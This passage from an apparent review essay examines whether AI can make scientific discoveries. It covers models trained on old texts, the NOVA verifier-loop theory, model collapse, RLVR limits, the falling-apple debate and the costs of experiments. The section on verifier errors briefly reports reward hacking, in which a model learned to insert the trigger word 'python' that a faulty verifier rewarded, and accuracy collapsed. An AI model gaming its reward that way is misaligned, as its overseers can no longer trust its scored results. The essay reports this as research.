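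He is right that prediction errors alone would not have led to the theory. But Einstein did have a problem to work on. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, while in special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905, no influence can travel faster than light. A program that compared the consequences of accepted theories could find this conflict without new data, but it would still need an idea for resolving it.

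### Models trained only on old texts

Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery it could not have read about. One way is to train it only on texts from before the discovery and see whether it makes the discovery itself. Felin and Holweg's imaginary model of 1633 would be an early example of such a model.

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that telling modern models to write as if they were in the past did not produce convincing period text. Depending on the model, up to 20 per cent of the outputs contained disclaimers, such as a statement that something was not yet known in 1914. A model that writes this has plainly learned about the later discovery, so researchers have begun to train models from scratch on old texts.

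In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions and discoveries, giving three examples: Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 photocopying patent. They report no results from these tests in the announcement.

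They do report a much smaller one. They gave models trained on pre-1931 text a few example programs in Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked for new ones. With 100 attempts per problem, the models solved some, though far fewer than similar models trained on the web. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that disguises a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model changed one plus sign to a minus, which produced the function that decodes the message. That is a real but very short inference about something outside its training texts.

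Even this model contained information about events after 1930. An earlier version could name Franklin Roosevelt as president and list his New Deal laws. The larger one also had some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues had filtered the texts for anachronisms, but documents can be misdated, and old books can have modern introductions or footnotes. Some newer programs for transcribing scanned pages also insert modern facts. The researchers used current Claude models to train theirs to hold a conversation, which shaped its behaviour. Their results contradict their description of such models as "contamination-free by construction". One misdated page that explains a discovery could be enough to spoil a test of whether a model can make that discovery.

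It is hard to show that nothing from after the cutoff has leaked into a model's training data. One method checks whether the model assigns lower probability to descriptions of events after the cutoff. *Lüshi-1840 (2026)*, which describes a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff in 1840, applies this method to histories compiled later. The probabilities did fall for later years, but they also fell for models whose training texts did not stop in 1840, including one trained on a collection containing the test work itself. A fall in probability is therefore poor evidence of a clean cutoff.

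Another method is to question the model directly. *A Language Model from 1913 (2026)* uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025, and counts correct answers about events after the cutoff as leaks. But a model may fail to recall something that was in its training texts. A modern language model also helped to select the events, which favours well-known ones, so the test could easily miss a leaked paper on an obscure branch of physics.

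If a model trained on old texts failed to discover anything, the result would also be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on conventional machine transcriptions of such texts learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 per cent. The failure might therefore be due to bad scans and too little text rather than a general inability of language models.

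The cutoff date also determines which step of a discovery the test covers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on texts up to 1911 could find general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. But in 1907 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are equivalent, so the model could have read what Zahavy considers the hardest part of the discovery. A test of that part would need training texts from before 1907 and a prompt that does not mention falling observers or lifts.

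In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues restate known discoveries as puzzles without the specialist terms and ask modern models to solve them, instead of using old texts. This lets researchers test much stronger models, but those models may have been trained on the solution and could recognise it despite the rewording. Whoever writes the puzzle also decides which facts go into it, as BACON's programmers did with the planetary data.

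## Limits of systems that generate, check and retrain on their own results

A system that makes one discovery can use it to look for the next. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by retraining on its own games, and several groups now apply the same idea to mathematics and science. Whether such a system would keep finding new things, or even find everything in its field, depends on which guesses it accepts and how retraining changes its later guesses.

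### Retraining without a verifier

Early work on these systems left out the checking step. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that language models can deteriorate when each one trains on text generated by the previous one, an effect known as model collapse. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to a gradual loss of information about the original data.

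A bag of 100 marbles, each a different colour, shows how this happens. Someone draws a marble 100 times, putting it back each time, and fills a new bag with copies of the marbles drawn. The chance that a given colour never comes up is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the new bag will lack about 37 colours, which cannot reappear in later bags. After enough repetitions, only one colour remains. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) uses the term "total collapse" for the equivalent outcome, in which a language model produces only a single word.

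The usual remedy is to keep the original data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse does not occur if each model trains on the original data and all the text generated so far. Some researchers think this only delays the collapse, according to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025).

Keeping old data protects what a model has learned, but it does not help the model tell a good new idea from a bad one. A verifier, such as a proof checker or an experiment, can do that. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that such verifiers can correct a model even when machines wrote nearly all of its training text. Nobody has established how little outside correction is enough, according to *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026).

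### The NOVA model

In *NOVA*, Salman Avestimehr, Ken Duffy and Muriel Médard analyse a loop that includes a verifier. In each round, a generator produces N candidates, the verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the system adds the accepted ones to an archive and retrains the generator on it. K is the set of all valid results in the domain, such as all correct proofs of a certain kind. Q(x) is the probability that the generator's next candidate is x. At any point, the next candidate belongs to one of three groups:

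- With probability M, it is valid and new to the archive.
- With probability A, it is valid but already in the archive.
- With probability U, it is invalid.

These three probabilities add up to 1. The verifier accepts a valid candidate with probability r, its true-positive rate, and an invalid one with probability δ, its false-positive rate. If repeats within a round are rare, a round yields about N × r × M new results. With N = 1,000 candidates, r = 0.9 and M = 0.01, a round yields about nine new results.

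Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard prove that if K is finite and the archive starts without errors, four conditions together ensure that the archive eventually contains every valid result and nothing else.

| Condition | Failure if it does not hold | Example of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| The system keeps every valid result it has accepted | Forgetting | It overwrites an old proof to save space |
| The generator keeps giving every undiscovered result enough of a chance | Exploration failure | It produces variations on one successful method and stops trying others |
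| The verifier accepts every valid result with at least some fixed probability | Acceptance failure | It expects 0.5 and always rejects 1/2 |
| The verifier never accepts an invalid result | Contamination | It passes a faulty program because the tests do not cover the fault |

For the second condition, "enough" means that a result's chances of being found, added up over all rounds, grow without limit. If a result has a 1 per cent chance in every round, the probability of missing it for 1,000 rounds is about 0.00004. But if its chance starts at 10 per cent and halves every round, the chances add up to 20 per cent, and the probability of never finding it is about 0.81.

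Under the third and fourth conditions, the verifier's two kinds of error have very different effects. A verifier that rejects nine out of ten valid candidates only slows the system down, because the generator will produce the same results again, but an invalid result that gets into the archive stays there.

The theorem gives no time limit, so finding a result could take longer than the age of the universe. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In an infinite domain, they ensure that the system finds each particular result at some point, but at no point has it found them all.

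### Results out of reach

If the generator gives a result zero probability, and retraining never raises that probability above zero, the system will never find the result. This is close to a tautology, and most language models give almost any string of words at least a tiny probability. But that probability can be too small for the system to find the result in practice.

Suppose a proof has 60 steps and a model gets each one right half the time. The model will need about 2⁶⁰ attempts, or a billion billion, which would take more than 36,000 years at a million attempts a second. But if the system has a lemma (an intermediate result) that marks the halfway point, it can search for the two halves separately. Each half needs about a billion attempts, so the whole search takes a little over half an hour. The lemma could come from a person or from the system's own archive. *NOVA* likewise lists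 human guidance and the combination of earlier results among the ways to extend what a generator can find.

Researchers disagree about how far current training methods extend a model's abilities. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes several attempts at each problem, a verifier scores each one, and training makes the attempts with above-average scores more likely. If every attempt fails, none is above average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the model therefore learns nothing from problems just beyond its ability.

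Researchers test whether training has added an ability by giving both the original and the trained model many attempts at each problem. Suppose the original model solves a problem on 1 per cent of its attempts and the trained model on 60 per cent. The original still has a 99 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 500 attempts, so training has made the model more reliable on a problem it could already solve. In tests on mathematics, logic, factual questions and code, *The Invisible Leash* (2025) finds that such training mostly preserves the set of problems a model can solve rather than expanding it.

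The curriculum paper argues that training on problems in a planned order can expand the set. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) suggests that the set can shrink at some stages of training and expand at others. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as open. Many of these studies use models far smaller than the best current ones, so they are better evidence of how the barrier works than of where it now lies.

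### Lock-in and anchoring

A system can also lose a result that was within its reach at the start. Suppose a domain contains two valid results, X and Y, and the generator produces one candidate per round, with equal chances for each. Retraining doubles the weight of whatever is in the archive, compared with everything else. If X happens to come first, Y's chance in the next round is 1 in 3. If Y does not appear then, its chance falls to 1 in 5, then 1 in 9, and by the tenth round after X's discovery it is 1 in 1,025. The probability that Y never appears is

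2/3 × 4/5 × 8/9 × 16/17 × … ≈ 0.42

The verifier made no mistake here, and Y was as easy to find as X. *NOVA* calls this lock-in. In the general version, each round of retraining multiplies Q(x) by e^(ηs(x)), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The score s(x) measures how strongly the archive favours x, and η sets the strength of the effect. If an accepted result keeps a higher score than an undiscovered one, the odds against the undiscovered one grow exponentially.

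Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, reach a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. In their mathematical model, when a problem has several correct solutions, training eventually leaves only the one that was most likely at the start. Worse, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that a weak model can get stuck on poor reasoning that sometimes produces the right answer.

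Anchoring prevents lock-in by pulling the generator back towards a fixed base distribution B in every round. B might be the original model, or come from continued training on the original data, much like the remedy for model collapse. The update becomes

new Q(x) ∝ Q(x)^ρ × B(x)^(1−ρ) × e^(γs(x))

with ρ = 1/(1 + λ) and γ = η/(1 + λ), where λ is the strength of the anchor. If B gives X and Y equal chances and λ = 1, each round of retraining multiplies the odds in favour of X by 2 and then takes the square root. The odds go from 1 to 1.41, 1.68 and 1.83, and approach 2 without ever passing it. Y's chance therefore never falls below one third, and the probability of missing it for 20 rounds is less than 0.0003.

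Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard prove in general that an anchored generator stays within a fixed factor of the base:

e^(−C) × B(x) ≤ Q(x) ≤ e^C × B(x)

If the generator starts at the base, C is ηL/λ, where L is the largest possible difference between two scores. The left side of the inequality keeps every result possible, but the right side limits how much the system can learn. In the example, no result can become more than twice as likely as it was at the start. An anchor this strong would rule out gains like the one from the halfway lemma, which made the second half of the 60-step proof about a billion times easier to reach. A weaker anchor allows larger gains, but also lets the chances of neglected results fall further.

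*Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) describes the same trade-off in language models. Constraining a model to stay close to its base model stabilises training but blocks solutions that the base model would not produce. The paper proposes a looser kind of constraint and reports that models trained with it solved problems that their base models could not.

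### How accurate the verifier has to be

In each round, the system adds about N × r × M new valid results to its archive and about N × δ × U invalid ones. The invalid share of the additions is therefore δU / (rM + δU). If people will tolerate a share of at most f, the highest acceptable false-positive rate is

δ* = rMf / (U(1 − f))

With r = 0.9, U = 0.5 and f = 0.1, the threshold δ* is 0.002 when M is 0.01. The table shows what happens if the verifier's false-positive rate stays at 0.002 while new results become rarer.

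| M | Threshold δ* | New valid results per million candidates | Invalid results accepted | Invalid share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 0.001 | 0.0002 | 900 | 1,000 | 53% |
| 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 90 | 1,000 | 92% |

The verifier is as accurate in the last row as in the first, but the system has used up the easy results. *NOVA* calls this the contamination trap. Retraining can make it worse, because the generator also learns from the invalid results. If a verifier's false-positive rate falls in proportion to the effort spent on each candidate, meeting the last threshold takes a hundred times as much effort per candidate as meeting the first. A person can also help by steering the generator towards a more promising area. If this raises M from 0.0001 back to 0.01, the system makes a hundred times as many discoveries and the threshold returns to 0.002.

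Verifiers differ widely in accuracy. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors in automatic verification. On one set of mathematics problems, a checker with fixed rules accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 per cent of the right ones. A language model used as a judge accepted 33.6 per cent of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2 per cent of the right ones. If the judge had the same error rates in a loop with M = 0.01 and U = 0.5, about 95 per cent of the additions to the archive would be wrong. A checker for formal proofs avoids nearly all these errors, but it guarantees only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express what its author meant.

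Rad and colleagues derive a much less strict threshold. In their analysis, training improves a model whenever r is greater than δ, and errors above that threshold affect only how fast it improves. They added artificial errors to the marking of Python programming tasks and found the threshold where they had predicted it. The language-model judge, with r = 0.838 and δ = 0.336, would easily meet this condition.

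The two thresholds are compatible because they apply to different things. Rad and colleagues consider repeated attempts at the same problems, where right answers become more common relative to wrong ones as long as the checker scores them higher on average. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard count what enters an archive. A careless checker can still help a system learn, but the answers it accepts are not reliable enough to keep as a reference, so a loop meant to accumulate knowledge needs the stricter threshold.

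A small experiment in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) supports this distinction. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the same programming tasks, rewarding one for programs that passed about three tests per task and the other for programs that passed about a hundred different ones. The weaker tests accepted many programs that failed the stronger ones, and an audit found that about 48 per cent of these programs were wrong. Yet after 400 training steps, the two copies' scores on new tasks differed by only 0.2 percentage points.

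The untrained model had already produced the same wrong outputs, and their share did not grow during training. The weak tests therefore did little harm to the model's ability, at least over a short run. But a library of all the accepted programs would have included the wrong ones.

*NOVA* also describes the verifier's false positives with a single rate in each round, which hides what kind of errors they are. Gupta and Joshi find that the kind of error usually matters more than its frequency. In one study, reversing the marks on 40 per cent of the problems lowered a model's final score only from 75.9 to 72.0 per cent. In another, the verifier wrongly rewarded answers that contained the trigger word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6 to 0.6 per cent as the model learned to use it. Predictable errors do more harm than random ones because the model can learn to repeat them. A low δ measured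 before training therefore offers little protection. One verifier's success at rejecting wrong answers fell from 68 to 17 per cent as the model producing them grew stronger.

### Why later discoveries cost more

Even with a perfect verifier, discoveries get more expensive. *NOVA* assumes that when the valid results are ranked from most to least likely, the result at rank j has a probability proportional to 1/j^α, where α is greater than 1. With α = 2, the tenth result is 100 times less likely than the first, and the hundredth is 10,000 times less likely. A result tends to turn up once the number of valid candidates is about one divided by its probability. The system therefore needs on the order of 100 valid candidates to find ten different results, and 10,000 to find a hundred. In general, for D discoveries,

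cost ∝ D^α

With α = 2, ten times as many discoveries take a hundred times as much computing, and each further discovery takes about ten times as much as before. If the total computing available doubles every year, the number of discoveries can double only every two years. With α = 1.2, ten times as many discoveries take about 16 times as much computing.

The law covers only the effort of generating candidates, not of checking them. It also requires that the valid share of the generator's output not shrink, and it stops applying when the domain is nearly exhausted. Above all, nobody knows α for any real science. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard suggest 2 for elementary mathematics and 1.2 for research mathematics, but describe these figures as placeholders. Taken literally, they would mean that effort rises more slowly in research than in elementary work. That is possible, since research may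 offer many results of similar difficulty, but even the first could take a great deal of effort.

The ranking is also a doubtful assumption, because a discovery can make later ones easier, as Newton's law of gravity did. An anchored generator cannot represent a large change of this kind, since its probabilities stay close to the base. The cost law is therefore most plausible for searches such as screening molecules, where one success may provide little information about the next.

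### New concepts and open-endedness

*NOVA* weights every result equally, so general relativity and a packing rule that saves a single bin would each raise D, the count of discoveries, by one. A system could make more discoveries each year while their importance declined, or fewer while it rose, and the cost law would not reflect either trend.

The model also takes the set K as given. A system that described chemical reactions only in terms of phlogiston, as STAHL sometimes did, might find every valid result it could state in that vocabulary. M would then fall to zero, and by the model's measure the system would have covered its domain without considering oxygen. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard acknowledge that they leave out conceptual reframing and new measurements.

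*Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) argues that most of the celebrated results of AI discovery come from systems that search with fixed concepts, in fields where results are easy to check. *Large Discovery Models* (2026) defines discovery as extending what a search can express, reach or model, but gives no algorithm for doing so. One could widen K to everything that some very general language can express, much as one can redescribe EURISKO's search. The theorem would then still hold, but a theory built on a new concept would probably still be too unlikely for the system to reach in practice.

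Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, do without a fixed set of results. They imagine an observer who studies what a system produces and tries to predict what it will produce later. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's average error in predicting result number T after seeing the first t results. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two requirements:

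- It is novel. However much the observer has seen, and whichever later result one picks, an even less predictable one comes after it.
- It is learnable. Seeing more of the earlier results always lowers the error for a given later result, so ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T.

A television showing random noise is learnable but not novel, because the observer soon learns the statistical pattern of the noise and nothing less predictable follows. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new patterns, it is novel but not learnable, because earlier patterns don't help the observer predict the next one. A good research laboratory can be both novel and learnable. Its later papers surprise a student who knows only the early ones, but reading the papers in between makes the later ones less surprising.

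By this definition, a system that covers a finite domain eventually stops being open-ended, because it runs out of surprises. Hughes and colleagues give the example of AdA, a program that learned to solve tasks in a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month of training, because both the tasks and the network were too limited.

An open-ended system can also leave large gaps in what it finds. Programs like AlphaZero kept producing strategies that surprised expert Go players, but other researchers found ways to win against re-implementations of AlphaZero, and these were simple enough for amateurs to learn. Neither endless discovery nor complete coverage implies the other. The definition of open-endedness also does not require results to be true, so a system that produced surprising but learnable errors would qualify. A system meant to create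 knowledge would still need a verifier.

Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a program that designs aircraft. A mouse could learn nothing from the designs, and an alien with vast knowledge of flight might find none of them new, but a student of aerospace engineering could find them new and learn from them. The observer's memory sets a limit too. Someone who reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles will eventually start to forget the earlier ones, and once they forget the definition of a derivative, having read it no longer helps them follow a later article on calculus. Hughes and colleagues conclude that human technology can remain open-ended for people only if they keep compressing their knowledge into a form their collective memory can hold.

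## Why discovery needs experiments and a choice of problems

In mathematics, a system that generates and checks its own results can run for years without data from the outside world. In physics or biology, checking a result usually requires an experiment, which takes time and materials. A cleverer system might need fewer experiments, but how few is unclear.

### The falling apple

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, thinks an ideal reasoner would need very little data. In his 2008 story *That Alien Message*, he claims that such a reasoner, connected to a webcam, would have invented general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. It might still prefer Newton's theory, but it would already have Einstein's "under direct consideration". The summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message* makes a weaker claim, that one or two frames would reveal only that falling objects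 accelerate at a constant rate. Even that would take four frames, since two show how far the apple moved, three give one value for its acceleration, and a fourth is needed to check that the value stays the same.

The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, disputed Yudkowsky's claim in 2023. titotal accepts that a few frames could reveal a good deal, including that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. But in Newton's theory any two masses attract each other, and two apples falling side by side don't visibly move together. If they each weigh 0.1 kilograms and are half a metre apart, the force between them is under three trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. titotal estimates that in ten seconds the apples would move by the width of a hydrogen atom. The correct distance is about 13 times larger, because titotal didn't divide by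 the apple's mass, but that is still only about a billionth of a metre. Henry Cavendish did measure such a force in the eighteenth century, using a 160-kilogram ball and a delicate balance shielded from draughts.

The frames also fit many other theories. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. To find that gravity weakens as 1/r² and not 1/r³, the reasoner would have to compare the pull at different distances. Over a fall of one metre, the Earth's pull changes by about 3 parts in 10 million under 1/r² and 5 parts in 10 million under 1/r³. Evidence for general relativity is even harder to get. It came from a shift of 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit, and from starlight that bends by 1.75 arcseconds as it grazes the Sun.

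titotal illustrated the argument with pictures of an apple and some grass, and then revealed that both were computer graphics. The programs that drew them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less about the evidence than they seem to. Newton's theory and general relativity predict the same three frames to within a tiny fraction of a pixel, so a reasoner that preferred Newton's theory for its simplicity would prefer it just as strongly after the third frame. Yudkowsky requires only that the reasoner be considering general relativity, whereas titotal wants the frames to support it, and points out that a monkey at a typewriter could write down the equations of gravity without deducing them.

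titotal is right about what the frames can support. But one of titotal's rival theories, the accelerating spaceship, is close to the idea from which Einstein started in 1907, so a reasoner that took it seriously might well invent general relativity. Yudkowsky's claim is therefore plausible for a reasoner with unlimited computing time, which no physical system has. titotal also concedes that a real AI would have far more to work with than a few frames.

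### How many experiments it takes

Suppose one of 1,024 wells is contaminated, and each is equally likely to be the one. Finding it requires 10 bits of information, because 1,024 is 2¹⁰. A yes-or-no test supplies at most one bit on average. A chemist who tests the wells one at a time gets much less than one bit from most tests, because the answer is nearly always "no". If she tests a mixture of water from half the wells, either answer rules out half of them.

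She can also run all ten tests at once, without waiting for each result. She numbers the wells in binary, with ten digits each, and prepares ten mixtures. The first contains water from every well whose first digit is 1, the second from every well whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results then give the ten digits of the contaminated well's number.

| Method | Tests | Days |
|---|---|---|
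| One well at a time | About 512 on average | About 512 |
| Half the remaining wells each time | 10 | 10 |
| Ten mixtures at once | 10 | 1 |

Real tests make mistakes. If each result is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a test yields at most

1 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits

so finding the well reliably takes about 10 / 0.53, or 19 tests. Even that assumes an ideal plan for combining the results. If the chemist simply repeated each of her ten tests five times and went with the majority, she would use 50 tests and still pick the wrong well about 8 per cent of the time.

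Clever thinking therefore reduces the work from 512 tests to ten, and the time from ten days to one, but no further. The chemist could do better only if she knew something else about the wells, such as which are near a factory, and that would also have come from observation.

The bound applies to information, so an experiment with many possible outcomes can provide more information than a yes-or-no test. A photograph holds millions of bits, which is partly why Yudkowsky's claim sounds plausible. But those bits help us choose between rival hypotheses only if the hypotheses predict different photographs. As titotal points out, a 400-megapixel camera in a dark room with its lens cap on records nothing more useful than a cheap camera would.

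How long each experiment takes can matter more than how many are needed. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues point out in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) that a computer can check a formal proof in seconds, while a quantum-mechanical calculation on a new material takes hours and trying to make the material can take months. If each attempt took three months and its design depended on the previous result, ten attempts would take two and a half years and 19 would take nearly five. A system that thought a thousand times faster would save almost none of that time.

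Faster computers do help in choosing experiments. According to King, finding the cheapest sequence of experiments exactly is too hard in general, but more computing power can give a better approximation. He describes BATCHIE, a program that chose which combinations of 206 drugs to test on 16 cell lines. It made useful predictions after about 4 per cent of the possible experiments.

### Problems that are easy to measure

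The well example begins with a question and a complete list of possible answers, but research rarely does. Bisht and colleagues argue that current AI agents are badly suited to running a whole investigation in the natural sciences. They accept that AI is a useful collaborator, and they do not dispute claims that AI can work autonomously in mathematics. They make four claims about current agents and illustrate them with the search for a solid material that can carry lithium ions through a battery.

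They claim first that AI draws research towards whatever is easy to measure. Training needs a numerical score and plenty of uniform data. MatterGen, a program that generates candidate materials, can be set to target high conductivity, stability where the material meets the electrode, or ease of manufacture, but somebody still has to decide which of these is holding batteries back.

As evidence, Channing and Ghosh cite an analysis of 41.3 million research papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations, but the range of topics shrank by 4.63 per cent. The decline is small and concerns scientists who chose to use AI, so it shows little about what an autonomous system would study. It does fit their list of features that make a problem suit AI, which include systematically generated data, clear measures of success and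 repeatable experiments. A field that lacks these has to build them before AI can help much.

### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Language models learn science mostly from publications, which leave out much of what scientists know. Bisht and colleagues write that experienced battery researchers know which published recipes leave impurities, which conductivity measurements reflect the sample's shape rather than the material, and which families of materials several groups have tried and quietly dropped. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people cannot fully put such tacit knowledge into words.

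Some of this knowledge is merely unwritten. King quotes a protocol's instruction to grow yeast "with shaking overnight". "Overnight" might mean 12 hours or 24, and the shaking might be at 20 revolutions a minute or 400. These choices can change the result. A protocol in a formal language has to specify them, and a robot can record what it did. The sense that a curve looks too clean is harder to write down. But people acquire that sense through practice, and a machine that worked in a laboratory might acquire it too, since neural networks already do many things that nobody can state as rules.

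Publications also leave out most failures. The best evidence that this matters comes from a 2016 study, cited by Bisht and colleagues, in which chemists trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. For new compounds of one type, the conditions chosen by the model worked better than those chosen by experienced chemists. The study shows that failures are valuable, but also that supplying the missing records closes the gap. An automated laboratory can save its failures with almost no extra effort.

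Bisht and colleagues argue that a model trained on published work will tend to reject whatever contradicts it. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which is impossible for a crystal whose structure repeats regularly. The pattern came from a new kind of crystal, ordered but not repeating, and Shechtman later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation. But many scientists were hostile to it for years, so the example does not show a clear difference between people and machines. In a more relevant study, which they also cite, language models in simulated research settings could extend known results but consistently failed to spot anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis.

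### Similar hypotheses and misleading tests

After a language model has learned from text, its developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which answers are better. Bisht and colleagues claim that this preference training pushes models towards consensus, and so towards similar hypotheses. They cite earlier work that found the training reduces the variety of a model's outputs.

They also ran their own experiment with 12 models from four companies. Each model read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. For each paper, it proposed a new hypothesis to extend the work, ten separate times. The researchers then estimated how many distinct hypotheses each set of ten contained, on a scale from 1 (all the same) to 10 (nothing in common).

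| Set of ten hypotheses | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| From one model, about one paper | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| From ten models, about one paper | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| About ten different papers | 6.5 | 7.4 |

Consulting ten models instead of one therefore adds less than one distinct idea, which is a warning against treating agreement between models as independent confirmation. But the experiment included no models without preference training, so we can't tell whether such training caused the similarity. The prompt also narrowed the choice by requiring each hypothesis to address a gap or open question identified in the paper. Ten scientists given the same instructions might have converged too, but the experiment didn't test this.

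Finally, Bisht and colleagues claim that most benchmarks do not measure the ability to do science. In one study they cite, models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays, presumably because the answers could be guessed from the wording. Most benchmarks also require only a single correct prediction, whereas an investigation can last months, with each result affecting the next question. They also cite a test with more than 25,000 runs of AI agents in eight scientific fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of the runs and revised a belief in response to a refutation in only 26 per cent.

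This is the most damaging of their findings, because conjecture and criticism cannot work if a refutation changes nothing. The design of the agents may not be at fault, however. In the same test, the choice of language model accounted for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation in success, and the surrounding software for only 1.5 per cent. Bisht and colleagues conclude that better software around the model will not solve the problem. The figures do not show whether a better model would.

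### What robots can do

King is more hopeful. Robots can already perform most routine operations in chemistry and biology laboratories, including handling liquids, growing cells and using microscopes. One mobile robot moved around an ordinary laboratory, operated instruments built for people, and searched for better catalysts. King also argues that science suits AI because studying nature involves no opponent who tries to mislead the program, whereas trading shares or defending a network may. He thinks machines can already carry out each component of science, and that the remaining problem is to integrate them.

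Instruments drift, clog and leak, so their readings can be wrong. A system that searches for high readings may find conditions in which the instrument reads too high, much as a model in training can learn to exploit its verifier's predictable errors. A prediction can also fail for many reasons. If a new battery material conducts worse than predicted, the theory may be wrong, the sample may be cracked, or the electrodes may be making poor contact. Experimenters separate these possibilities with controls, such as measuring a material whose conductivity they already know.

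Existing systems also need more than "integration". King himself writes that they all choose from a small set of experiments that people have defined. Adam, for example, could choose among growth experiments on yeast but could not have invented a different kind of test. King says more advanced systems will have to invent new experimental actions, recognise when an instrument is inadequate and change how they represent a problem. Connecting existing components would not give a system these abilities. His account is therefore closer to that of Bisht and colleagues than his optimism suggests, although he expects much faster progress.

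### Simulation as a substitute

If experiments are slow, a system could run simulations instead. Bisht and colleagues recommend using simulations as verifiers during training, since physics software can test far more ideas than a laboratory and can produce the failed results that journals leave out. This works perfectly in chess because the rules completely describe the game, but a simulation of nature shows only what would happen if its model were right.

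A simulation can fit the data even though it leaves out a real process. Suppose a light foam ball cannot fall faster than 14 metres a second because of air resistance. Dropped from 5 metres, it lands after 1.05 seconds. A simulation without air can match this time if someone reduces gravity from 9.8 to 9.0 metres per second squared. For a drop of 100 metres, however, the adjusted simulation predicts 4.7 seconds, while the real ball takes 8.1. King warns of this effect, in which a wrong value for one quantity makes up for a process that the model leaves out. Revealing the missing air resistance would take a new measurement, such as a drop from a greater height, rather than more runs of the simulation.

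Battery materials have the same problem. A simulation of a perfect crystal leaves out the boundaries between the grains of a real sample, which slow the ions down. Bisht and colleagues also discuss GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that proposed 2.2 million crystal structures based on their computed stability. When it was published, other researchers had made 736 of them. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this count doesn't show what share could be made. But a later review judged that the overwhelming majority were not new, could not be made with current technology or had no practical use.

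Even when physicists know the laws, the calculation may be too large to carry out. An exact description of 50 quantum particles with two states each can require 2⁵⁰ numbers, or about a million billion, and each further particle doubles the total. Researchers can train a neural network to imitate a slow simulation, but Channing and Ghosh report that such networks fail when conditions change, for example from smooth to turbulent flow or from the present climate to a future one. In some of these cases, making a material is the quickest way to find out how it behaves.

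### Whether choosing a problem is a kind of knowledge

Since experiments are limited, someone has to decide which questions deserve them. Bisht and colleagues distinguish this ability from problem-solving because it involves scientific importance, practicality, the needs of a field and the human wish to understand. Channing and Ghosh stress that scientists settle research agendas through struggle and negotiation. King thinks a question's importance is partly a matter of knowledge and partly social. A machine could estimate how much an answer would reduce uncertainty or help other fields, but in his view it could not decide on its own which human needs come first.

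King's division is the most useful of these views. Suppose two battery projects cost the same. One has a 60 per cent chance of improving conductivity, and the other a 20 per cent chance of stopping the material from breaking down at the electrode. The second is the better choice only if its result would be worth more than three times as much. The two percentages are estimates that can be right or wrong, and so can the claim that breakdown at the electrode currently stops such batteries from lasting. Anyone who learns these things first has new knowledge, which a machine could produce. But whether long life matters more than easy recycling depends on what people want from a battery.

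Questions asked without a practical purpose can also differ in importance. Newton's law of gravity applies to planets, tides and cannonballs, so it was worth more to science than a rule for one planet would have been. A machine could rank questions by how widely their answers apply, without consulting human needs. It would still be preferring broad explanations, but that preference is part of the aim of explaining the world.

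A machine with strange purposes could still create knowledge. If it spent a century cataloguing the shapes of pebbles on one beach, its true findings would be new, even if no one wanted them. Choosing problems poorly would therefore make autonomous research less useful, but it would not show that a machine cannot make discoveries.

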